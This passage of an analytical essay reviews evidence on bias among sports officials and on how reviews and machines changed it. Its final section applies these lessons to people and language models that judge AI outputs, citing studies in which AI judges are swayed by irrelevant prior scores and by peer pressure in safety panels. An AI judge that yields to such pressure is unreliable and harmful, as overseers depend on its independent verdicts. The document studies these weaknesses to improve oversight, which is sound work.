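The crowd seemed to matter least in the Premier League, and Nevill and his colleagues think its referees have learned to resist it. They point out that a full-time psychologist works with these referees on making decisions under pressure, while referees in the lower divisions have no such support. But the difference was 3.7 percentage points in the Premier League and about six points in the other divisions together. With only 1,107 Premier League cards in the season without crowds, the gap between these figures could easily be chance.

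Their evidence on trends is stronger. Visitors' share of Premier League yellow cards fell from 56.5% in 2010/11 to 52.5% in 2018/19, the season before the league introduced video review. In the Championship, the share barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.4%. Training may reasonably explain the Premier League's larger fall, but the league also employs the best referees, who are used to large crowds, and visiting players may have become better behaved.

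Researchers have also used training to explain different patterns. In 2013 Nevill argued that home advantage had fallen most in the lowest division because trained referees could resist its small crowds but not the Premier League's large ones. In the later study, the Premier League's referees appear to resist crowds best. Both could be true, since the two studies used different measures and periods, but the effect of training needs a more direct test because it could explain either pattern.

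Experience does not seem to be a substitute for training in reducing bias. Jarrett reports that experienced referees in Picazo-Tadeo's Spanish data were as biased in giving cards as less experienced ones. The results of the videotape experiment were similar, though those of the Thai boxing experiment suggested that experience might help. Referees may not learn from years of experience because nobody tells them which of their decisions the crowd influenced.

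Picazo-Tadeo and colleagues recommend teaching referees to ignore crowd noise. This would be a sensible remedy if referees use the noise as a cue when making decisions. A league could test the training by giving it to a random half of its referees and comparing their decisions with those of the rest. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

### Publicity about racial bias in basketball

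In May 2007 the New York Times ran a front-page story about racial bias among referees in the NBA. It was based on research by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers, which a journal published in 2010. Three referees work each game, and Price and Wolfers tested whether the difference between black and white players' fouls depended on how many of the three were white. Their approach can be written like this:

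fouls per 48 minutes = player's usual rate + referees' usual rates + β × (player is black) × (share of referees who are white) + adjustments

Without racial bias, β should be about zero. A rough player or a strict referee alone can't produce a nonzero β, because the model already accounts for each person's usual rate.

Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, repeated the test with newer data from before and after the publicity.

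| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes when all the referees were of the other race |
|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (the original data) | 0.18 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.23 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | 0.00 |

Players averaged about 4.4 fouls per 48 minutes, so the bias had been about 4 or 5%. The middle row covers games that the original study hadn't used, played before anyone had read about the bias. If the first result had been a fluke, the bias should have disappeared in those games. The fall after 2007 is less certain. Its standard error is 0.13, so it is significant only at the 10% level.

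Pope and colleagues looked for signs that the league had fixed the problem itself. Of 66 regular referees, 11 stopped or greatly reduced their work after the publicity, but those 11 had been no more biased than their colleagues. The new referees were no less biased than the others. The league hadn't started using more racially mixed crews, and its officials said they had neither discussed the study with referees nor changed the referees' training or incentives. Pope and colleagues concluded that referees had most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the bias.

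*Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious in its journal version, which also mentions pressure from the league and adjustments by players as possible explanations. Another possible explanation is the FBI's investigation of an NBA referee, Tim Donaghy, over betting on games, which became public in the summer of 2007. It gave every referee good reason to expect closer scrutiny, whether or not he had read about racial bias.

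Even without that scandal, referees would have learned from the publicity about the bias and also that outsiders with years of data could check their calls and might do so again. Pope and colleagues leave open whether telling referees privately would have worked as well. A private report would be enough if awareness alone reduced the bias, but it might achieve little if the referees changed their calls because they feared exposure.

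### Cameras that graded umpires

In baseball, researchers can compare ballparks as well as years. From 2004 to 2008, about a third of Major League ballparks had QuesTec, a system of four cameras that tracked each pitch. The league used the system to grade umpires, not to overturn calls, and considered an umpire's performance substandard if more than 10% of his calls differed from the system's.

Parsons, Sulaeman, Yates and Hamermesh (2011) examined 3.5 million pitches from those years to see whether umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race. SMU, the Texas university where Sulaeman worked, gives these results:

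| Change in the probability of a called strike when umpire and pitcher were of the same race | Parks without cameras | Parks with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| White pitchers | +0.25% | −0.33% |
| Minority pitchers | +0.63% | −1.03% |

Umpires moved between parks, so differences between individual umpires are unlikely to explain the result. In parks without cameras, umpires favoured their own race mainly on pitches at the edge of the strike zone, where a wrong call is easiest to defend. In parks with cameras, the bias reversed (right-hand column), whereas it should have been close to zero if cameras had only stopped the favouritism. Umpires may have overcorrected, or some of the apparent effect may be noise.

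The researchers also found that umpires favoured pitchers of their own race at poorly attended games but not at well-attended ones, and only on pitches that couldn't end the batter's turn. This is compatible with the research on home crowds, because home supporters want strikes for their own pitcher, whatever his race or the umpire's. They press the umpire to favour the home side, not pitchers of his own race. As in Tetlock's experiments on accountability, the effect of an audience depends on what it wants. However, large crowds also tend to come to important games, and the bias may be absent there simply because umpires concentrate harder.

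Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012), in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, disputed the main finding. They used data from 1997 to 2008 and found little evidence of racial bias, with or without cameras. Some of the disagreement came from the data and from how the two research teams had classified people's race, but most of it came from whether the model used one figure for each pitcher's usual share of strikes or two, one for parks with cameras and one for parks without. The cameras had a significant effect on racial bias only when the model used two figures.

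Either choice is defensible, so a finding that depends on which one is made is fragile. Some of the groups were also small. Between 2004 and 2008, black umpires judged only about 2,550 pitches by black pitchers. The evidence that monitoring removed racial bias is therefore weaker than it appears from the original figures. Tainsky and colleagues did find that umpires called a larger share of pitches as strikes in parks with cameras, which suggests that the cameras affected their work in some way.

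### Who appoints the judges and who sees their scores

In figure skating and ski jumping, judges from several countries score each performance, and they give higher scores to their compatriots. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares how the two sports chose judges for competitions such as the Olympics. Ski jumping's international federation selected the panel, while skating let national federations choose. Zitzewitz reports that ski jumping chose its least biased judges and skating its most biased ones.

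Judges seem to have responded to these incentives. Ski jumping judges showed less national bias in minor competitions than in major ones, perhaps to protect their chances of judging at the Olympics. Skating judges showed more bias in minor competitions, and Zitzewitz suggests that pressure from their federations may have made them more biased than they wanted to be. That would be host pressure, since the federation that controls a judge's career also has athletes in the contest.

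When a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges marked the jumper down slightly, which cancelled the advantage. But in skating, the other judges also gave higher scores to a skater with a compatriot on the panel, which Zitzewitz takes as evidence that judges were trading votes.

Later evidence from ski jumping is less encouraging. *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022) summarises a study of about 15,000 jumps between 2010 and 2017, in which judges, especially those from more corrupt countries, still favoured their compatriots. The study found no significant sign that the other judges adjusted their scores in response. Central appointment may therefore limit bias, but it doesn't eliminate it, and other judges can't always be relied on to correct it. With only two sports to compare, it is also hard to separate the effect of who appoints the judges from other differences between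 skating and ski jumping.

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union made scoring more objective and temporarily enlarged the judging panels, but it also stopped revealing which judge had given which score. It argued that anonymity, like a secret ballot, would make promises to trade votes worthless, because a judge could break one without anyone finding out.

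According to Zitzewitz, bias grew by about 20% after judges became anonymous. This modest rise may be due to chance, and the other reforms happened at around the same time, so it doesn't prove that anonymity made judging worse. But it doesn't support the Union's claim that anonymity would improve judging either. Anonymity also made bias harder to measure, because outsiders could no longer compare individual judges' scores. They could still check whether skaters did better overall when a compatriot was on the panel.

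Keeping judges' individual scores secret can reduce or increase bias, depending on its cause. Secrecy should help a judge who wants to be fair but fears the federation, provided that the federation can't find out the scores. But it also removes the risk of exposure for a judge who is happy to favour a compatriot. A sport could try to protect the first judge and still catch the second by hiding individual scores from federations and showing them to an independent reviewer.

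The Union also began to discard the scores of three judges out of 12 at random. This doesn't reduce bias on average, since a biased judge is no more likely to be discarded than a fair one. It only adds luck. If the judges' scores for a performance have a standard deviation of s, averaging a random nine of the 12 adds an error with a standard deviation of

√(s²/9 × (1 − 9/12)) = s/6

With a spread of 0.3 points, for example, the error would typically be about 0.05 points, enough to reverse the order of two skaters who are almost level. Zitzewitz recounts that the statistician Jay Emerson noticed a case in which the random selection had changed who won a medal. The Union then began to scramble the order of the scores on its published sheets, which made such cases harder to find.

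### Neutral umpires in cricket

International cricket has tried to remove the influence of national loyalty by appointing umpires from countries that aren't playing. These neutral umpires also don't depend on the host country's cricket board for their careers, but they still hear the home crowd. If they show less home bias than home umpires in front of similar crowds, national loyalty or pressure from the host board would explain the difference better than crowd noise.

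Test matches played during the pandemic are hard to use as a test of whether neutral umpires reduce home bias. In 2020, travel restrictions led the International Cricket Council to let home umpires take charge of Tests, the longest form of the international game, for which it had previously required neutral ones. Many of those matches also had small crowds or none, and the council gave each team an extra unsuccessful review of umpires' decisions per innings. Both changes could have offset any increase in bias from using home umpires. Even if home sides gained nothing overall, neutral umpires might still be worth having when crowds return.

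## What happened when machines began to review or replace officials?

In the 2000s, cameras graded baseball umpires but did not change their calls. Since 2006, several sports have allowed a machine or a second official to reverse a call during play, and South Korean baseball has given one kind of call entirely to a machine. Reversals correct some mistakes. The possibility of being reversed may also change how officials make the original call, because they know a mistake could be exposed in front of the crowd within seconds.

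| System | Who can start a check? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Eye review in tennis, from 2006 | A player | The machine |
| Video assistant referee in football | Another official | The referee, on matters of judgement |
| American strike-zone challenges, from 2026 | The batter, pitcher or catcher | The machine |
| Korean automated strike zone, from 2024 | Nobody, since the machine makes every call | The machine |

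The tennis and American baseball systems use challenge review, in which an affected party can ask for a call to be checked. In both sports, review has mainly changed which mistakes officials make. There is less evidence that it has changed how well they tell one kind of case from another. Replacing the official with a machine stops reputation and circumstances from influencing the call, but every call then depends on how the league has translated its rule for the machine.

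### Tennis officials called more balls in

Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so researchers can judge officials by the same standard with and without review. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it, all played between 2005 and 2008. The records don't include the officials' original calls, so the researchers inferred them. For example, if a player hit the ball out but still won the point, the officials must have called it in.

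Once machines could review their calls, officials called more close balls in. When a ball landed out by less than 20 millimetres, under a third of its width, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed in by the same margin fell by 4.1 points.

The fall of 4.1 points could easily be chance on its own, but comparing both sides of the line gives stronger evidence of a shift. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the nearest 40 millimetres inside it by 14.5 points, which is statistically significant. The gap shrank to 10.2 points, and was no longer significant, when Almog and colleagues used only the tournaments they had observed both with and without review, which was about half as many. The shift is therefore probable but not certain.

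Officials may have preferred to call balls in because a mistaken "out" call can lead to a second argument. If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger normally wins the point. But an "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye then shows the ball was in, nobody knows how the rally would have ended. The chair umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute that decision too.

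The threshold model of a doubtful call shows how this could affect close calls. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the official, the official should call the ball out only when more than 50% sure that it was. If the prospect of an argument makes a mistaken "out" call 1.2 times as bad as a mistaken "in" call, the threshold rises to 1.2 / (1.2 + 1), or about 55%. The official would then call a ball in when between 50% and 55% sure that it was out.

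Among mistakes within 100 millimetres of the line, players had 33.8% of the wrong "in" calls reversed but only 21.6% of the wrong "out" calls. An official who cared only about avoiding reversals would therefore have called more balls out, which is the opposite of what happened.

But officials may also have learned from the reversals. Without review, they made more mistaken "out" calls than mistaken "in" calls, as Whitney's research on how people see moving objects would predict. Hawk-Eye may have shown them that they were doing this, and they may have corrected for it. With review, the two kinds of mistake were almost equally common:

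| Per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistakes corrected after a challenge | 0 | 3.5 |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Officials' reactions during a match fit both explanations. They became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and less likely after it reversed an "in" call. The reaction to each reversed "out" call was 8.9 points larger. Officials who particularly dread the argument after a mistaken "out" call would react this way, but so would officials who are discovering that they call too many balls out. The reversals were also not random, because players choose which calls to challenge. A senior official told the researchers that umpires had received no instruction to call more balls in.

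Almog and colleagues found no evidence that officials became careless overall once a machine could correct them. After adjustment for differences between the matches, the rate of mistakes on balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. But for the hardest calls, on serves landing within 20 millimetres of the line, the rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

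Most of the benefit therefore came from the corrections, even though players' challenges reversed only just over a quarter of the mistakes near the line. Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in officials' first calls also made review more valuable, unless a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a mistaken "out" call. The two are probably about equally harmful in tennis, but in medicine or criminal justice one kind of mistake can be far worse.

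### Video review and home advantage in football

Football's video assistant referee (VAR) is an official who watches replays and can advise the referee to reconsider. According to *When technology meets judgment*, a study of the Premier League, the system covers goals, penalties, direct red cards, and cases in which the referee has punished the wrong player. It doesn't cover ordinary yellow cards or added time, so much of the research on home bias concerns decisions that the VAR could not have changed.

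Home bias also differs from home advantage, which is the tendency of home sides to get better results for any reason. Video review could remove all home bias from penalties and barely affect results, because the bias decides few matches. A fall in home advantage would not prove that referees had become fairer, either.

*Video assistant referee and home field advantage* (Abbate, Cross and Uhrig, 2025) covers the top football divisions of 16 countries between 2009 and 2019. Leagues introduced video review at different times, which helps to separate its effect from general trends in the sport. Offsides and yellow cards fell, but the effect on home advantage was negligible. The data end before the pandemic, so empty stadiums can't have affected the result. Abbate and colleagues suggest that review may achieve little when its scope is narrow.

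Gasparetto and Loktionov (2023), in *Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate referee bias on professional football?*, looked at referees' decisions in 2,279 matches in Brazil's top division.

| Average per match | 2016–2018, without video review | 2019–2021, with video review |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cards, home side | 2.16 | 2.24 |
| Yellow cards, visitors | 2.55 | 2.30 |
| Red cards, home side | 0.14 | 0.14 |
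| Red cards, visitors | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Penalties for the home side | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Penalties for the visitors | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Gasparetto and Loktionov conclude that the bias against visiting teams shrank but did not disappear. The gap in yellow cards almost closed, although video review doesn't cover them, while the gaps in penalties and red cards remained. If review had reduced bias by correcting decisions, one would expect the reverse. *When technology meets judgment* suggests that review might affect yellow cards indirectly, since referees who feel more closely watched may handle borderline conduct differently.

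The pandemic is at least as good an explanation as video review. Brazilian clubs played without spectators for much of 2020 and 2021, and the gap in yellow cards narrowed by a third of a card per match, about as much as Bryson and colleagues found when crowds disappeared in 17 countries. Comparing averages before and after 2019 can't separate the two causes. Research on empty stadiums has the same problem. *The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches*, a review of that research, lists the spread of video review as another possible reason why referees' bias fell.

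In Turkey, the bias against away teams seems to have persisted under video review. *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction* reports that away teams fared worse in yellow cards and penalties both with and without it. The paper argues that referees' own decisions may explain the bias better than outside pressure does. This doesn't follow, because video review doesn't remove the pressure from the crowd and the host club, and referees can still give in to it on decisions that nobody reviews.

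### At the pitch-side monitor

When a decision depends on judgement, the VAR can advise the referee to watch the replay on a monitor beside the pitch. The referee must remain visible, so the monitor usually stands near the halfway line, close to both teams' benches and often in front of home supporters. If a crowd can influence a referee who is reconsidering a decision, this seems a likely place for it.

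Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, collected every monitor review from four Premier League seasons, 2021/22 to 2024/25. In 1,520 matches, VARs sent referees to the monitor 250 times. Referees changed their decision 233 times and kept it 12 times. In the other five cases, they had not originally seen the incident. Without those five, the overturn rate was 95%.

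This could mean that VARs are referring the right decisions. They are supposed to step in only for a clear and obvious error or a serious missed incident, so most of the decisions they refer should be wrong. Walker and colleagues cite research by Spitz and colleagues on 2,195 matches in 13 countries. It found that the share of correct decisions on major incidents rose from 92.1% to 98.3% with video review. The research left out incidents on which its panel of referees disagreed, so it applies best to clear mistakes.

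The high overturn rate could also reflect deference. A referee at the monitor knows that a colleague who has seen the replays thinks the decision was wrong, and that thousands of people are waiting. Suppose VARs are right in 95 of every 100 referrals. Referees who judged each replay independently and correctly would overturn 95 decisions, while referees who always gave in would overturn all 100. The observed rate is close to both. If VARs were right only 80% of the time, a 95% overturn rate would suggest a great deal of deference, but Walker and colleagues didn't assess which decisions were correct.

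An independent panel could settle this by judging the same incidents without knowing what the referee or the VAR had decided. If the panel often agreed with the referee's original decision, referees would be giving in to the VAR too easily.

There is some evidence that a VAR's rank affects whether referees accept their advice. Garretsen and colleagues found that in the top Dutch division, younger and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions, and referees were more likely to dismiss their advice. Referees may be more willing to contradict a junior colleague, or junior VARs may refer more doubtful cases, in which case referees would be right to reject more of their recommendations.

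Walker and colleagues found no link between crowd size and referees' decisions at the monitor, but with only 12 decisions maintained after review, they could have missed a large effect. Nine of the 12 concerned the home side. They suggest this might reflect the closeness of home supporters, but about seven would be expected anyway, because 60% of all reviews concerned the home side. A maintained decision about the home side can also go against it, as when a referee still refuses it a penalty after watching the replay.

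Since the 2025/26 season, Premier League referees have also had to announce and explain these decisions over the stadium's loudspeakers. Researchers could compare seasons before and after this change to see whether addressing the crowd makes referees less willing to change their minds in favour of the visiting team.

### Baseball players choose what the machine checks

Major League Baseball introduced its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system in 2026. The umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call by tapping their head. A screen shows the crowd where the pitch went, and the machine's ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right.

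*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,447 challenges in the 1,974 games up to 24 August, about four per game. The machine overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) gives a figure of 54% for the whole season.

Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so the share of challenges that succeed overstates how often umpires are wrong. Bleacher Report quotes the league as saying that umpires were right on 93.5% of calls at one point in the 2026 season, up from 92.7% over the same number of games in 2025. An umpire makes roughly 150 such calls in a game, so about ten were wrong. Players had two or three of those overturned, or about a quarter of the mistakes, much as in tennis. This estimate is rough because the league may not define a mistake exactly as the machine does.

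Players leave mistakes uncorrected partly because they want to save their challenges. Let q be the player's estimate of the probability that the call was wrong, G the value of overturning it, and V the value of keeping a challenge for later. Ignoring other costs, a player should challenge if

qG > (1 − q)V, which gives q > V / (G + V)

If overturning a call is worth as much as keeping the challenge, the player should be at least 50% sure the call is wrong before challenging it. If overturning it is worth three times as much, 25% is enough.

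Players don't always use their challenges when the most is at stake. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes two calls from the first inning of different games, each with two outs and both challenges available. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals didn't challenge a called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base, although tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds successfully challenged the first pitch of his at-bat with nobody on base, when much less was at stake. Marte may have thought the pitch was a strike. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from an unchallenged call whether the player agreed with it, failed to notice the mistake or was saving the challenge.

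Skill at challenging also affects who benefits. Blum reports that catchers were far more successful than batters. Over the season, overturned calls gave Cincinnati a net gain of 16.8 runs, while Cleveland had a net loss of 13.4. A team that is poor at spotting mistakes gets fewer of them corrected, even if umpires treat all teams alike.

### How umpires responded to the challenges

To find out whether umpires changed their calls, Lee and colleagues examined 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. They measured every pitch against the same reference zone. If d is the distance in inches by which a pitch falls inside an edge of that zone, their basic model of the umpire is

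probability of calling a strike = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here α is the location of the umpire's decision threshold. If α is 1, the umpire is as likely to call a strike as a ball when the pitch is an inch outside the reference zone. The other number, σ, measures how gradually the calls change from balls to strikes near that threshold, so a lower σ means greater sensitivity. If σ is 0.8 inches, the umpire calls a strike on 73% of pitches 0.8 inches inside the threshold and 27% of pitches equally far outside it.

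Both measures were already changing before 2026, so Lee and colleagues projected the trend from the previous 11 seasons and compared the projection with umpires' actual calls. The boundary moved inwards more than projected at every edge except the top. Sensitivity, or how well umpires tell balls from strikes, had been improving for years and was about as high as projected, so there is no clear sign that the challenge system sped up the improvement.

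The main effect on mistakes was fewer wrongly called strikes. Umpires wrongly called strikes on an average of 41.9% of fastballs just outside the zone between 2015 and 2025, but on only 25.0% in 2026, though part of this drop reflects the earlier trend. They wrongly called balls on about 15% of fastballs just inside the zone in both periods. A smaller zone would normally lead umpires to call more good pitches balls, but their greater sensitivity seems to have offset this for most types of pitch. Changeups, which are slower than fastballs, were an exception. Umpires wrongly called 18.1% of good changeups balls in 2026, compared with an average of 13.3% before.

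Fear of being overturned may not be the reason for the shift. The league redefined the strike zone in the same year, and all umpires came under the system at once, so there was no comparison group. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the difference between the old and new zones. But umpires might have tried to match the machine's zone simply because it was the new standard, even if no player could have challenged them.

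Umpires' responses to individual reversals are more revealing. After the machine changed a ball to a strike, which showed that the umpire's zone was too small, the zone expanded for the rest of that game, mainly at the edge where the mistake had occurred. After the machine changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but this could have been chance. Lee and colleagues compared these cases with challenges that the umpire had won, so being challenged is not enough to explain the difference.

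Neither adjustment was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. Still, a change that fades so quickly looks more like an attempt to avoid repeating a public mistake, or a brief correction in perception, than a lasting improvement in judgement.

An umpire who wants to avoid reversals might also favour the side that is more likely to challenge, for example when one team has run out of challenges and the other still has two. According to Almog and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that uneven challenge pressure can shift umpires' thresholds within a game. If umpires do favour the side that can still challenge, challenge review may reduce one kind of pressure on officials and create another.

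Status bias decreased in 2026, most clearly for batters. Before then, umpires tended to give star batters a smaller strike zone and star pitchers a larger one, in line with Kim and King's results for pitchers. The challenge system could explain the change, because the other team can now challenge a call that favours a star. However, Lee and colleagues measured status by earlier All-Star selections and had only one season with challenges, so the decrease needs to last longer before anyone can be confident of it.

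Umpires still used their largest strike zone when the count was three balls and no strikes and their smallest when it was no balls and two strikes, although the zone shrank at both counts. If umpires use the count to help judge where a pitch went, they believe these calls are correct, and the threat of reversal may do little to change that belief. But the same argument should apply to a star's reputation, so it doesn't fully explain why the difference between stars and other players narrowed while the difference between counts remained.

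### The machine behind the plate in Korea

The Korea Baseball Organization went further in 2024 by having a machine judge every pitch that the batter doesn't swing at. The umpire hears the result through an earpiece and announces it, and players can't challenge the call. In *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, Cho and Lee (2026) examined 1.2 million pitches from 2021 to 2026 to see what disappeared when umpires stopped making these calls themselves.

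They divide the change in each call into two parts. One is the difference between the machine's strike zone and the average zone human umpires had used, and the other is the loss of the adjustment an umpire would have made for the situation. Suppose umpires called a certain pitch a strike 50% of the time on average, but only 43% of the time when the batter had two strikes. If the machine always calls it a strike, the probability of a strike call in that situation rises by 57 percentage points. Of these, 50 come from the new zone and seven from the loss of the umpire's adjustment.

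For pitches near the edge of the zone, Cho and Lee found these adjustments:

| What influenced the call? | Human umpires | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Batter well ahead in the count | 6.1 points more likely to call a strike | No detectable effect |
| Batter with two strikes | 6.7 points less likely to call a strike | No detectable effect |
| Catcher's skill at making pitches look like strikes | A lasting difference between catchers | Indistinguishable from chance |
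| Star batter | Slightly fewer strikes | Small advantage gone |

The machine uses only the pitch's path and the batter's height, so it would be surprising if these influences had survived. Cho and Lee's study is more useful for showing how large they had been. The catcher's skill, known as framing, was worth a few runs per season, and a star batter's advantage about one. The estimate for stars is uncertain because it depends on how precisely Cho and Lee compare pitches in the same location. Song, Kang and Paulsen (2026) had attributed a decline in star batters' results to the loss of umpires' favour. Cho and Lee think much of that decline appears only because the earlier study used a single season as its baseline.

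In the United States, when players could challenge calls, baseball umpires moved their whole strike zone but still adjusted it to the count of balls and strikes. In Korea, where a machine took over the calls, that adjustment disappeared. Review changes officials' incentives but leaves the judgement to them, so some of their habits survive, whereas replacement removes even the habits that nobody challenged.

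But Korean umpires had judged the top of the strike zone largely by height above the ground, whereas the machine scales it to the batter's registered height. The change therefore hurt tall batters. For each extra centimetre of height, the switch raised the proportion of high pitches called strikes by a further 0.75 percentage points. For a batter ten centimetres taller than a teammate, that proportion rose by 7.5 points more than it did for the teammate, even though nobody favoured or disliked either player.

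The practical effect was small because few pitches fall where the old and new zones differ. Cho and Lee estimate at most one extra strike in every 23 turns at bat. A ten-centimetre difference in height changed the chance of reaching two strikes or three balls by less than two percentage points. Pitchers still adapted by throwing more high pitches, though right-handers had begun to do so before 2024. Cho and Lee found no sign that batters changed which pitches they swung at.

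The machine is an imperfect measure of how accurate the umpires had been, because they were not trying to apply its zone. In 2023, their calls matched the zone the machine later used 91.6% of the time. Some of the other 8.4% were mistakes under any definition, but others were correct by the standard that players and umpires shared at the time.

Defining the strike zone for a machine also takes judgement. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Major League Baseball spent seven years deciding what its system should enforce. The rulebook defines the zone as a three-dimensional space whose height depends on the batter's stance. Lee and colleagues recount that early versions based more closely on that definition produced calls that players found unfamiliar. The league eventually chose a flat rectangle at the middle of home plate, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's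 height. Fans praised the system for making "correct" calls, even though its zone differs from the rulebook's.

The league also had to decide how much authority to give the machine. It surveyed people in the sport in 2024:

| Preferred system | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Human umpires with challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Human umpires alone | 38% | 30% |
| Machine makes every call | 8% | 23% |

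Players may have had selfish reasons for their answers, since full automation would make catchers' skill at framing pitches less valuable. But Wang and colleagues found that the league also wanted to preserve gamesmanship, and challenges gave players a new way to exercise it. A human umpire can also make the call if the machine fails, although at Wimbledon in 2025 the umpire didn't make the missing call.

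With a machine, a league can change the standard for everyone at once. In 2025 the Korean league lowered both the top and the bottom of its strike zone by 0.6% of the batter's height, or about a centimetre for someone 180 centimetres tall. The machine applied the change to every batter from the start of the season, whereas human umpires might have taken months to adopt it, and some might never have. Anyone who wanted a different zone now had to persuade the league, because arguing with the umpire could no longer change a call.

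## Which remedies from sport work for people judging AI?

Most measures that sports have tried against biased officiating have a counterpart for people who judge AI outputs. The direct evidence for these counterparts is patchy, and most of it concerns overreliance on an AI rather than giving way to other people.

| Measure in sport | Counterpart in AI work | Evidence from people or models that judge |
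|---|---|---|
| Headphones that block crowd noise | Hiding model names and other raters' scores | Indirect: names and scores do sway judgements |
| A line judge's call before the machine's | Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's | A trial with clinicians, with no gain in accuracy |
| More officials | Several raters who judge separately | Experiments with AI judges |
| Cameras that grade umpires | Hidden test items with known answers | Experiments that measured overreliance but didn't try to reduce it |
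| Judges chosen by an international federation | Reviewers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | Indirect: studies of auditors |
| Stopping play for a video review | Protected time | Experiments: fewer mistakes, but people still followed wrong advice |
| Publicity about a bias | Telling raters about a bias in their own work | Warnings to AI judges |

### Hiding names and scores

A developer can hide from raters which model wrote an answer, how other raters scored it and which answer the company hopes will win. Hiding the model's name should reduce host pressure as well as status bias, because raters who can't tell their employer's model from a rival's can't favour it to please the employer. The evidence is indirect, because experiments with model names and with undeserved votes on comments show that such information sways people but didn't test a blind procedure at a company that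 rates AI. Knowing the name can also help a rater, for example by prompting them to check references from a model that often invents them.

Earlier scores can sway AI judges too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had models grade answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models also saw a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Although this score had nothing to do with the answer, the paper concludes that prior scores compromise the judges' independence. A developer can easily hide an irrelevant score, but hiding earlier scores is harder when an answer goes through several revisions and the judge needs to know what was wrong with the previous version.

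### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A tennis line judge has to call the ball before Hawk-Eye shows where it landed. An overseer can likewise write down a verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of this order with 70 American clinicians who diagnosed written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other made a diagnosis before seeing it. Both groups then received a summary of where their analysis and the AI's agreed and differed.

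Clinicians who judged the case before seeing the AI's answer scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, compared with 75% for clinicians without the AI. The three-point difference between the first two groups could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so relying on it was usually sensible. However, an overseer's main task is to catch the AI's errors, and an average over all cases is weak evidence of how well clinicians did when the AI was wrong.

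In the same trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system. The AI's supposedly independent list then contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with 1 of 29 when the AI answered first. An AI that has read the overseer's verdict may agree with it for that reason, so the verdict should stay hidden from the AI until both have answered.

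Recording a verdict doesn't stop people from changing it. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues still moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates on average, though after two weeks they may have forgotten their own estimates. People seem more likely to keep their first answer when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which the first answers of 27 participants differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, but it was exploratory and the group was small.

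Recording workers' first answers can itself create social pressure. Almog notes that collecting an answer before showing the AI's recommendation reveals exactly how often a worker adopts the recommendation, and makes clear to workers that someone is tracking this. His annotators followed good advice too rarely when an evaluator could see that record. An employer who wants the benefit of independent first answers should therefore hide them from whoever decides on pay and promotion.

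Designers can also make people think of a reason why the AI might be wrong before they accept its answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, and a reviewer with a client waiting might type anything just to be able to approve the answer.

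### Panels of independent judges

Several raters who judge separately can outvote one who gives way to pressure, provided the pressure doesn't reach them all. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested what happens when it reaches every rater. Six small language models labelled content safe or unsafe, first alone and then after reading messages from six invented colleagues, who either abstained or all gave the wrong label. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

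| Harmless items wrongly flagged | Average model | Panel of six |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After the colleagues abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
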